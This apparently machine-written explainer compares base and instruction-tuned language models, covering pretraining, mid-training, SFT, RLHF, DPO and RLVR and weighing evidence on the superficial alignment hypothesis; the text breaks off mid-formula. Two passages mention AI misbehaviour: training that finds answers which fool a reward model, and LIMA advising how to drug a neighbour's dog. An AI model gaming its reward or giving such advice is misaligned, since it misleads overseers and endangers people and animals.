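# Base models and instruction-tuned models: what pretraining data and post-training each contribute to capability and control

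## How a base model is trained and turned into an assistant

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make the models behind chat assistants in two broad steps. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, usually on much less data, to produce an instruction-tuned model that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests.

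Pretraining and post-training adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network outputs, so nobody can tell which stage produced an ability or habit just by inspecting the finished assistant's weights. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining and the steering of its behavior from post-training. Researchers have disputed that division since. Much of the dispute depends on what text each stage uses and what counts as an error in each.

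### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer fixes a vocabulary of tokens, such as common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video company Bilibili that has a vocabulary of 65,029 tokens. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

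Training of this sort needs no human labels, because the document itself supplies the right answer at each position. For a text of N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the average, over all positions, of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. (Raising e to the power of the average gives the perplexity, another common way to report the same quantity.) The training software works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves all the weights a little way downhill. The size of the step is the learning rate.

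The pretraining objective does not measure whether text is true or helpful. The model gets as much credit for predicting a false sentence as a true one if both follow a given opening equally often.

### The data mixture, and the late stage called mid-training

Training text comes from several sources, and the developer decides how much of each to use. A data mixture gives each source i a weight wᵢ, where the weights are at least zero and sum to one, and the software draws training text in those proportions. Training then reduces the loss Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the average loss on source i. Raising a source's weight makes errors on that source count more in the total.

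Most leading companies keep their data mixtures secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the shares for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Web pages make up 76.1% of 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Most of the remainder is scientific papers in their original typesetting code; Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. These proportions differ from those in the pool of text the team collected. Code, for example, was about 1.5% of the pool, and the mixture repeats it roughly three times. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test results from the proportions, and used it to find the best mixture under a limit on repetition.

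The next stage, mid-training, uses the same loss but different data. For Olmo 3, it covers 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the first stage's total. About 19% of the data is synthetic mathematics, 20% is code and 14% is synthetic questions with answers. Another 8% is "thinking traces", long worked reasoning written by other models, and 6% is instructions paired with responses. The rest is web and PDF text that passed a stricter filter. Developers often lower the learning rate during this stage. Li and colleagues reduced it to 1% of its peak over the last 400 billion of Index's 2.8 trillion tokens while raising the share of books, papers and encyclopedias. One more stage completes the Olmo 3 base model. It adds 50 or 100 billion tokens, including long documents, and extends the text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

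Papers differ on whether mid-training is part of pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and places it between pretraining and post-training. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, treats it as the later part of pretraining. The second usage fits what developers release as base models, since Olmo 3 Base and Index-1.9B-Base have both been through such a stage.

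### Training the assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with good answers written by people or stronger models. The loss is again the negative log probability of the next token, but only the answer tokens count towards it, so the model learns to produce such answers to such prompts rather than the prompts themselves. SFT uses much less data than pretraining. For Index, Li and colleagues gathered more than ten million pairs, kept fewer than 100,000, and trained on them at a fiftieth of the peak pretraining learning rate.

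A conversation has to reach the network as a single string of tokens, so the developer also defines a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. When someone types a question, the software wraps it in these markers, adds the one that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue until it produces the closing marker. The assistant is still predicting the next token, in a kind of document where a helpful reply comes next. A base model may never have been trained on these markers. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, recommends a different prompt format for Meta's Llama 3 Base because the special tokens are untrained in that model.

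SFT supplies one answer to copy. Preference training uses comparisons instead: a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and an answer that the judge rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. Its usual loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximise

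E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

for prompts x and answers y. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood at the start of this stage, and KL measures how far the two distributions over answers have drifted apart. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. Without that penalty, training can find answers that fool the reward model and please nobody. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

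The choice of pairs affects how well DPO works. To teach Index to refuse, Li and colleagues first used refusals written by people as the preferred answers. The model gave these sentences low probability, and training it to make them more likely caused it to refuse too often and forget other things. They got better results by using the model's own refusals, which they produced by telling it to refuse in a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). On their in-house test, scored out of 3, DPO as a whole raised writing from 2.47 to 2.59 and barely changed mathematics and reasoning, which went from 1.95 to 1.96.

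Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that tests answers to problems, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that passed. The model isn't given worked solutions to imitate, so it must sometimes produce a passing answer on its own for training to have anything to reinforce. This is why researchers argue over whether the method adds any ability.

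### One prompt, two models

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares the base and instruct versions of Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral. Asked to list three causes of World War I, the base model produced a page from a homework-help website, with ID numbers for the student asking and the user replying, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for answers. On other prompts it looped, repeating variations of one question. The instruct version wrote replies addressed to the reader, with headings, bold type and numbered lists.

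The two runs differed in prompt format as well as weights. The university gave the base model the bare prompt and gave the instruct model the same words inside its chat template. People normally use each model this way, so the comparison fairly shows what each tends to do. But it is a poor test of whether the base model could name three causes of the war, because a bare request could plausibly open a homework page, and the model may continue that page instead of answering.

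A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do when asked in the ordinary way. Its *capability* is what it can do given a stated way of asking and a stated budget of attempts or computation. *Elicitation* is getting the model to show a capability it has, through better prompts, more samples or a little extra training.

Confusing a model's propensities with its capabilities can make a benchmark score misleading. While testing data for mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of a model on instruction data in plain text and another on the same data with special chat tokens. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the plain-text version scored 49.43 and the other scored 0. The second model tended to insert chat markers throughout its output, and the team attributes the zero mainly to the grading script failing to extract answers from that output. Writing the chat template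 in ordinary characters gave a score of 46.02. If this diagnosis is right, the model could still do arithmetic, and removing the markers before grading would have been enough elicitation to recover most of the score.

### How the recipe changed

The post-training recipe of 2022 had three steps, and Lambert's book follows what became of it.

| Year | Model | What followed the base model |
|---|---|---|
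| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT on about 10,000 examples; a reward model from comparisons on 33,000 prompts; RLHF on 31,000 prompts |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT on about 1 million examples; about 1 million preference pairs; RLVR on about 10,000 prompts |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | SFT on over 100,000 reasoning samples; large-scale RLVR; SFT on about 800,000 samples; a last round of mixed reinforcement learning |
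| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | General SFT; separate specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning; a merger of the specialists into one model |

In Tülu 3, RLVR was a short final refinement. DeepSeek made it the main stage of post-training, and in an experimental model, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model with no SFT. DeepSeek then filtered samples from that line of training to build the first SFT dataset for R1 itself.

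The 2026 recipe merges specialist models into one through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single student model writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of whichever specialist covers the subject. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten each behind DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Laboratories have not converged on the method, though, and GLM-5 runs three stages of reinforcement learning before the distillation step.

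The tasks also grew longer. On one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science (figures reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). When no program can check the result, developers now rely heavily on other language models as graders, which brings back some of the weakness of the old reward models.

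These changes have shifted computing from pretraining to post-training. The same talk includes an estimate by the outside research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI together, in which pretraining falls from 67% of their computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections. By contrast, Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training. Most of what outsiders can check about the two steps comes from open models like this one, whose post-training is far lighter than what frontier companies now use.

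### Instruction data inside "base" models

Companies often give each stage to a separate team. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) describes that arrangement and doubts that the work divides so neatly. Many models released as "base" have already been trained on instructions and answers, which supports his doubt.

To measure the effect of instruction data, Li and colleagues trained the same checkpoint of Index for another 50,000 steps in two separate runs, one on natural text alone and one with 7% instruction data added. The run with instruction data scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects (51.21, compared with 43.75 without it), and on GSM8K (28.89, compared with 12.81). It scored lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages (57.80, compared with 63.21). Bilibili released full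 versions of both models and calls the one without instruction data "Pure".

The report treats the gains as inflated benchmark scores. That is plausible for the multiple-choice tests, since instruction data contains many exam-style questions. It is less clear for GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution and its score more than doubled. Practice on similar problems could have taught the model some real arithmetic or made it familiar with the test's format. The experiment measures the size of the effect but can't distinguish between these two explanations.

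Olmo 3 is a milder case. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training with and without instruction data and thinking traces, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Including them raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. They had deliberately kept such data out of the first stage of training, partly because its outsized effect on test results would have made it harder to compare other sources. But the classifier that selected high-quality web pages for that stage was trained on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations, so the web text also leans slightly towards an assistant's style.

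*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that instruction data making up about 1% of the training samples substantially reduces the SFT a model needs later and makes reinforcement learning work better. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes much further, converting whole pretraining collections into instructions and answers, up to about 300 billion tokens, and pretraining models on those instead of the original documents. Pretraining text can also be used in SFT, and it supplied 40% of the tokens in the best SFT run for Index.

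Olmo 3's mid-training mixture holds about 16 million instruction documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe, reports that the SFT set that followed holds 2.1 million examples. By number of examples, then, most of the assistant's instruction data came before the developers called the model a base model, and a comparison of the base model with the assistant counts all of that earlier data as pretraining.

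## The case that pretraining supplies ability and post-training directs it

The usual source for this view is a short passage in *GPT-4*, the web page OpenAI published to introduce the model in 2023. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process", since RLHF did not improve its exam results. It attributed the steering of the model to post-training, since the base model needed carefully engineered prompts to get it to answer the questions at all.

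OpenAI's explanation starts from the pretraining data, which contained correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, strong and weak reasoning, and statements that contradicted each other. A model that predicts such text well has to be able to write both good and bad solutions. A question on its own might lead to either, or to something that isn't an answer. RLHF makes the good answer the usual one. On this account, the model could already solve the problem after pretraining, and RLHF changed only how often it does so when simply asked.

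In an undated explainer, OpenAI also calls pretraining the step that teaches a model "intelligence". In 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki made a related argument based on pretraining loss.

### The exam comparison

The evidence is in an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested both the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, ranging from the SAT and LSAT to sommelier certification. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

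Each prompt began with several solved problems from a similar exam, each with a written explanation followed by the correct letter. The model then wrote an explanation for the new problem, and OpenAI took the model's answer from that text. This is a sensible test of the claim because a document that opens with worked answers will probably continue with another, so the prompt gives the base model the direction that post-training would otherwise supply. Any remaining gap between the base and post-trained models should mostly reflect ability.

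The average score barely changed after RLHF, but scores on individual exams often did. The mean size of the change was 5.5 points, with 13 scores rising and 15 falling. Advanced Placement (AP) Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Much of this is probably chance, because the exams are short. A rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest, is only three questions out of 25. Still, the other chemistry exam also rose, by nearly 12 points, and the other economics exam also fell, by nearly 7. RLHF may have improved ability in some subjects and reduced it in others without much changing the average, but OpenAI gave no error bars to help settle this.

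The general claim about post-training is also broader than this result. OpenAI left written answers out of the comparison because its way of collecting them probably favored a model that follows instructions. The finding therefore covers multiple-choice questions and provides little evidence about essays or long solutions. It is also limited to RLHF as of early 2023, before developers made RLVR a main stage of training. OpenAI said in the announcement that RLHF lowers exam performance "without active effort", so the tie depended on work to prevent that drop.

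OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining mixture, and the base model scored 92.0% on GSM8K. This is consistent with the claim that the ability came from pretraining, but it came partly from text that the developers chose because it resembled the test questions.

In two other results in the report, RLHF did more than get the model to answer. The first is on TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong answers are popular sayings and misconceptions. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then produced a large improvement. Holders of the view can explain this. A model that predicts text will tend to write "You can't teach an old dog new tricks", whatever else it has learned about dogs, because that is what people usually write. (OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.) The second result suggests that post-training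 can also damage something the base model did well. On a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, and post-training made that match significantly worse.

### InstructGPT and the argument from cost

OpenAI held a version of this view before GPT-4. It wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out by prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that this training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

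In the research paper behind that announcement, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported using 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.) This gap is fair evidence that GPT-3's abilities came from pretraining, but it isn't conclusive, since a little training can sometimes complete a skill that a network almost has. The argument doesn't carry over to the leading companies today. If the SemiAnalysis estimates in the previous section are roughly right, post-training now takes more than half of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

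In InstructGPT's best-known result, people preferred the answers of its version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time.

The judges were about 40 contractors, and the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API. About 57% of the prompts were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were questions or items to classify. On such open-ended prompts, a model that doesn't do what the user asked will lose, however much it has learned. One of the paper's examples is a request, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

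Ouyang and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-3's responses with a better prompt. Two of them spent an hour each looking for an opening text that would get it to follow instructions, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. With this prompt, the preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%. Equal models would score 50%, so the prompt closed two-fifths of the gap.

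None of this measured whether the small model could do things that the large one couldn't. On public benchmarks of ability, RLHF by itself made the models worse at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings on HellaSwag and translating French into English, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reversed most of the loss, though the models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Preference ratings rose while benchmark scores stayed level or fell, which is roughly what we would expect if post-training only directs the abilities that pretraining supplies.

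At least one gain isn't purely a matter of taste. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The experiment can't show whether post-training directed the model to stick to the source, as people want, or improved its ability to summarize.

I think the more telling evidence in the paper is less famous.

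InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was English and very little of it was code. It can't have learned French or programming from so few examples. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered one question about a piece of code about half the time. The team kept no counts, so these are only examples, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions across abilities it already had.

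### LIMA and a thousand examples

If post-training only directs abilities the model already has, a small amount of it should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* with a 65-billion-weight base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves in the even tone of a helpful assistant.

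Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Anthropic's Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. The team also fine-tuned the same base model on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, which allows a cleaner comparison because both models start from the same pretraining. LIMA did better than this model with only 1,000 examples.

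Further experiments supported the same conclusion. When the team increased the number of training examples up to sixteenfold for a smaller model with 7 billion weights, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers did not improve. Choosing better example answers did help. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's original thousand examples, which contained only single exchanges, also helped. LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations before the addition and on 1 of 46 afterwards. Zhou and colleagues argue that 30 examples could hardly have taught a model to converse, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining.

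That inference is plausible for conversation, but the team did not score mathematics or code against known answers. Most prompts were requests for things like advice, recipes and stories, and the judges picked the answer they preferred. The plateau has the same limit, because it shows that more answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, stopped making a small model seem more helpful to ChatGPT. A model could reach that plateau and still improve a lot with further training in algebra.

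LIMA is also weaker evidence about control than about ability. Its thousand training examples included 13 in which the assistant partly or fully declined a request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. When someone asked what to slip into a neighbor's dog's food to make it sleep, LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain how to use it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. A thousand examples were enough to set the model's usual manner but not to make its behavior reliable.

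### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues call their claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, along with many formats, and that alignment then shows it which of those formats to use with people.

It is hard to say what evidence would refute this claim, because the same change can count as both a format and a capability. Suppose a model gets word problems wrong when it answers at once and right when it writes out its working first. Fine-tuning it to write out its working teaches it a format, but also raises its score. The same problem arises in the LIMA paper, which reports that a consistent style of answer improved performance and suggests that the style may have helped the model reason in steps. The claim also doesn't quantify "almost entirely".

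Because the terms were this loose, supporters and critics of the hypothesis argued about different claims. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the supporting arguments into three kinds. Some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, point out how few examples a base model needs. Others point out how few of its weights have to change. A third group points out that a good prompt is sometimes enough, without changing any weights. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that a handful of examples should bring a model to its best possible score, and showed that this often fails.

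### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a single measure for all of these arguments. It is the length of the shortest message that would let someone with a computer and a copy of the base model reach a given accuracy on a task, such as 70% on school mathematics problems. If a very short message is enough, the model must already contain nearly everything the task requires.

Formally, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution over them and a rule S that scores an answer to an input. The score of a program P is its average result,

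score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

for inputs x from that distribution. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The complexity given a model is the same quantity when the program can also read the model's weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is how much information the model holds about the task at that score. These definitions extend Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but short programs can do them well with access to a pretrained model. The paper doesn't define "short" or "well" because its authors see no principled cutoff for either, so it plots the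 whole trade-off between length and score.

No general method can compute the shortest program, so the team looked for short ones and measured those. Each of the three older arguments gave them a way to search. They wrote the programs in Python and did not count the standard software libraries.

- **Data.** The program contains some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then runs it. The model itself compresses the examples, with a technique that spends about −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gives probability p. This is the pretraining loss counted in bits, so examples that the model finds predictable take up very little space.
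- **Weights.** The program contains a small set of extra weights, which it attaches to the frozen model. The team trained these on the full dataset first, and only the finished weights count towards the length.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

The experiments used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model from Hugging Face, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. Most used each model as it stood after its first stage of pretraining. This is a good choice because the Olmo team kept instruction data and worked reasoning out of that stage and added them in mid-training. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as writing only in lower case or using no commas.

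Prompting tends to give the shortest useful programs, stored examples do best at medium lengths, and extra weights give the longest programs.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% (its best) |
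| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% (its best) |

With an empty prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation (a measure of overlap with a reference translation, out of 100). The program that runs a model with an empty prompt is already 2,952 bits long. The program that brings Olmo3-32B to 72.2% is only 1,406 bits (176 bytes) longer, and the one that improves Olmo3-7B's translation is 130 bytes longer.

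These numbers are the strongest quantitative evidence for the view. There is room in 176 bytes for a signal about which kind of document the model is in and what an answer should look like, but not for instructions on how to understand English word problems and do the arithmetic.

One result doesn't fit well with the idea that directing a model takes little information. Olmo3-7B needed a program five times as long to reach its best score on IFEval as on GSM8K, although following rules about commas and lower case seems like just what alignment is supposed to teach. The two best scores aren't comparable, so this only hints that controlling the form of a model's output can take more information than drawing out its ability to do arithmetic.

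### What post-training did to the length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the exercise with untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. An untrained Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of hundreds of kilobytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely changed the score. They conclude that pretraining makes a high score reachable and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

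The first half of this conclusion is fairly secure. Every length in the table is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found, and finding one would only strengthen the case that the pretrained model already had the ability. The weaker half is the requirement that the task be complex without a model. The team had no way to estimate how long a program would have to be without one, so it couldn't calculate how much information a model holds about a task. For word problems in English, it seems safe to assume that this length is large.

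Upper bounds are more of a problem for the collapse, which compares two of them. The program for SmolLM3, for example, is 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6 gigabytes, so the program evidently replaces the whole model. But by the paper's own estimate, the dataset used to train those new weights is only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should produce much the same weights and be over a thousand times shorter. (The team tried the lowest learning rate only when replacing the whole model, which may be why this program is missing from their results.) After that correction, post-training would still shorten the program a great deal, but by much less than the headline figure implies.

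Another difficulty is that the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and says it could partly explain the collapse. If developers train a model on practice problems, its weights already hold information that the program would otherwise have to supply. As a check, the paper repeats the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference, but it gives those results only as plots.

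A collapse of this kind can't establish the paper's interpretation that post-training brought back something the model had learned earlier. A model that learned all its arithmetic in post-training would also need only a very short program at the end. Evidence that the ability was there beforehand has to come from the pretrained models alone, and such evidence exists for Olmo3-32B on GSM8K.

The same evidence supports this view less well for SmolLM3. No program that the team found, of any length, took the pretrained model above 58.4% on GSM8K, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. On IFEval the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. A better search might have got more out of the pretrained model. Some of the gain probably also came from mid-training, since SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the end of its first stage and the start of post-training, and the paper's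 definition of pretraining covers only the first stage. Still, on these figures, later training added 24 points on GSM8K that the team could not get from the pretrained model, so "almost entirely" overstates pretraining's contribution.

### The replies to earlier critics

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning, when a superficial process should level off quickly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes a target score for this reason. A small program may be enough to reach 78.4% on GSM8K, while the last few points require far more information. They suggest this may be why even their largest programs did not improve much on that figure.

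This works as a defense of the new definition, but it gives up some of the old claim. The critics were right about the facts, and the hypothesis now fits them because it no longer covers the top of the range. It has also become hard to refute, because without a fixed length or score, a defender can always choose a lower target. The curves are informative whether or not they are called "superficial", and it may be better to report them and drop the word.

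Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a stronger reply to Chen and colleagues (2025). Chen and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show after only its last layer is retrained, the layer that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. GSM8K required more than that, so they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran this method on Olmo3-7B, it gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and other ways of adapting the model did better with fewer bits. Retraining the last layer is a poor way to draw out what a model can do, so its failure on GSM8K is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

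They also correct an earlier argument for the same view. Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3 that would still be 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times the size of the largest fine-tuning dataset in the later study. Since the dataset is enough to reproduce the changes, the size of the compressed changes greatly overestimates the information in them.

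### Short programs that do a lot of work

A deeper limit of the measure is that it counts a program's length but not the computation needed to find or run it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. The rules and the training procedure fit into a short program, so chess at a very high level has low complexity by this definition, even without a pretrained model, although an untrained network can't yet play at that level.

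The same objection applies fully to RLVR, the kind of post-training on which the leading companies now spend the most. A reinforcement-learning script and a generator of checkable problems might take up only a few kilobytes and run for weeks on thousands of processors. If the model became much better at mathematics, the definition would count the change as a small addition of information, whether the training had uncovered an old ability or built a new one through long practice. The objection doesn't apply to the short prompts behind the GSM8K result, because they involve no training.

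## The case that post-training builds ability of its own

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis think post-training can create abilities, or at least make a weak ability usable. Their first evidence came from supervised fine-tuning, the method LIMA used. Much stronger evidence came later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Scores that keep rising with more examples

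Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or wherever the data ran out. They tested arithmetic word problems, coding, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which require the model to recall one fact in order to look for another. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

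P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. A curve of this kind never goes flat, but its returns diminish. If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. (Accuracy can't pass 100%, so the law must fail eventually.) Better base models stayed ahead at every dataset size, so pretraining still mattered a great deal to the final score.

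Style stopped improving sooner than reasoning did. The team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes leveled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. The paper also reports that, on mathematics, the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning mistakes (r² of 0.98) more closely than formatting mistakes (r² of 0.93). This adds little, because nearly every wrong answer contains a slip in reasoning or calculation, so the total and the number of reasoning mistakes are bound to move together.

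*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the last-layer study by Chen and colleagues discussed above, found a similar split. The changes it counted as superficial were enough to make answers safe and inoffensive, but the model still lagged on arithmetic and TruthfulQA. This only mildly supports the case, because the method is poor at drawing out ability.

Another result from Raghavendra and colleagues undercuts LIMA's evidence. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand GSM8K training problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the other 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA paper's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24% of the time. On multihop questions, the judge did favor the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. These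 results don't settle where the arithmetic ability came from. A good prompt might have produced part of the gain, as a very short one did for Olmo3-32B.

The same paper tests whether a model can learn to use facts from after its pretraining. The team wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data for Llama 3 8B ended. One direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and its two-step partner asks who that artist's father is. After fine-tuning on the direct questions and answers, the base model got 37% of the two-step questions right, and a version first trained on older multihop questions got 55%. Most of that gap was there before they saw the new facts, when the two models scored 12% and 27%. The gap was much wider when the team put the relevant event in the prompt, with the base model scoring 34% and the other 71%.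 Part of this gap was probably due to the manner of answering, because LIMA's examples alone raised the base model's score to 48% in this setting. The remaining 23 points seem more likely to come from practice at combining facts.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without this step. It applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

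For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each one for reaching the right result and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The training algorithm then compared each reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

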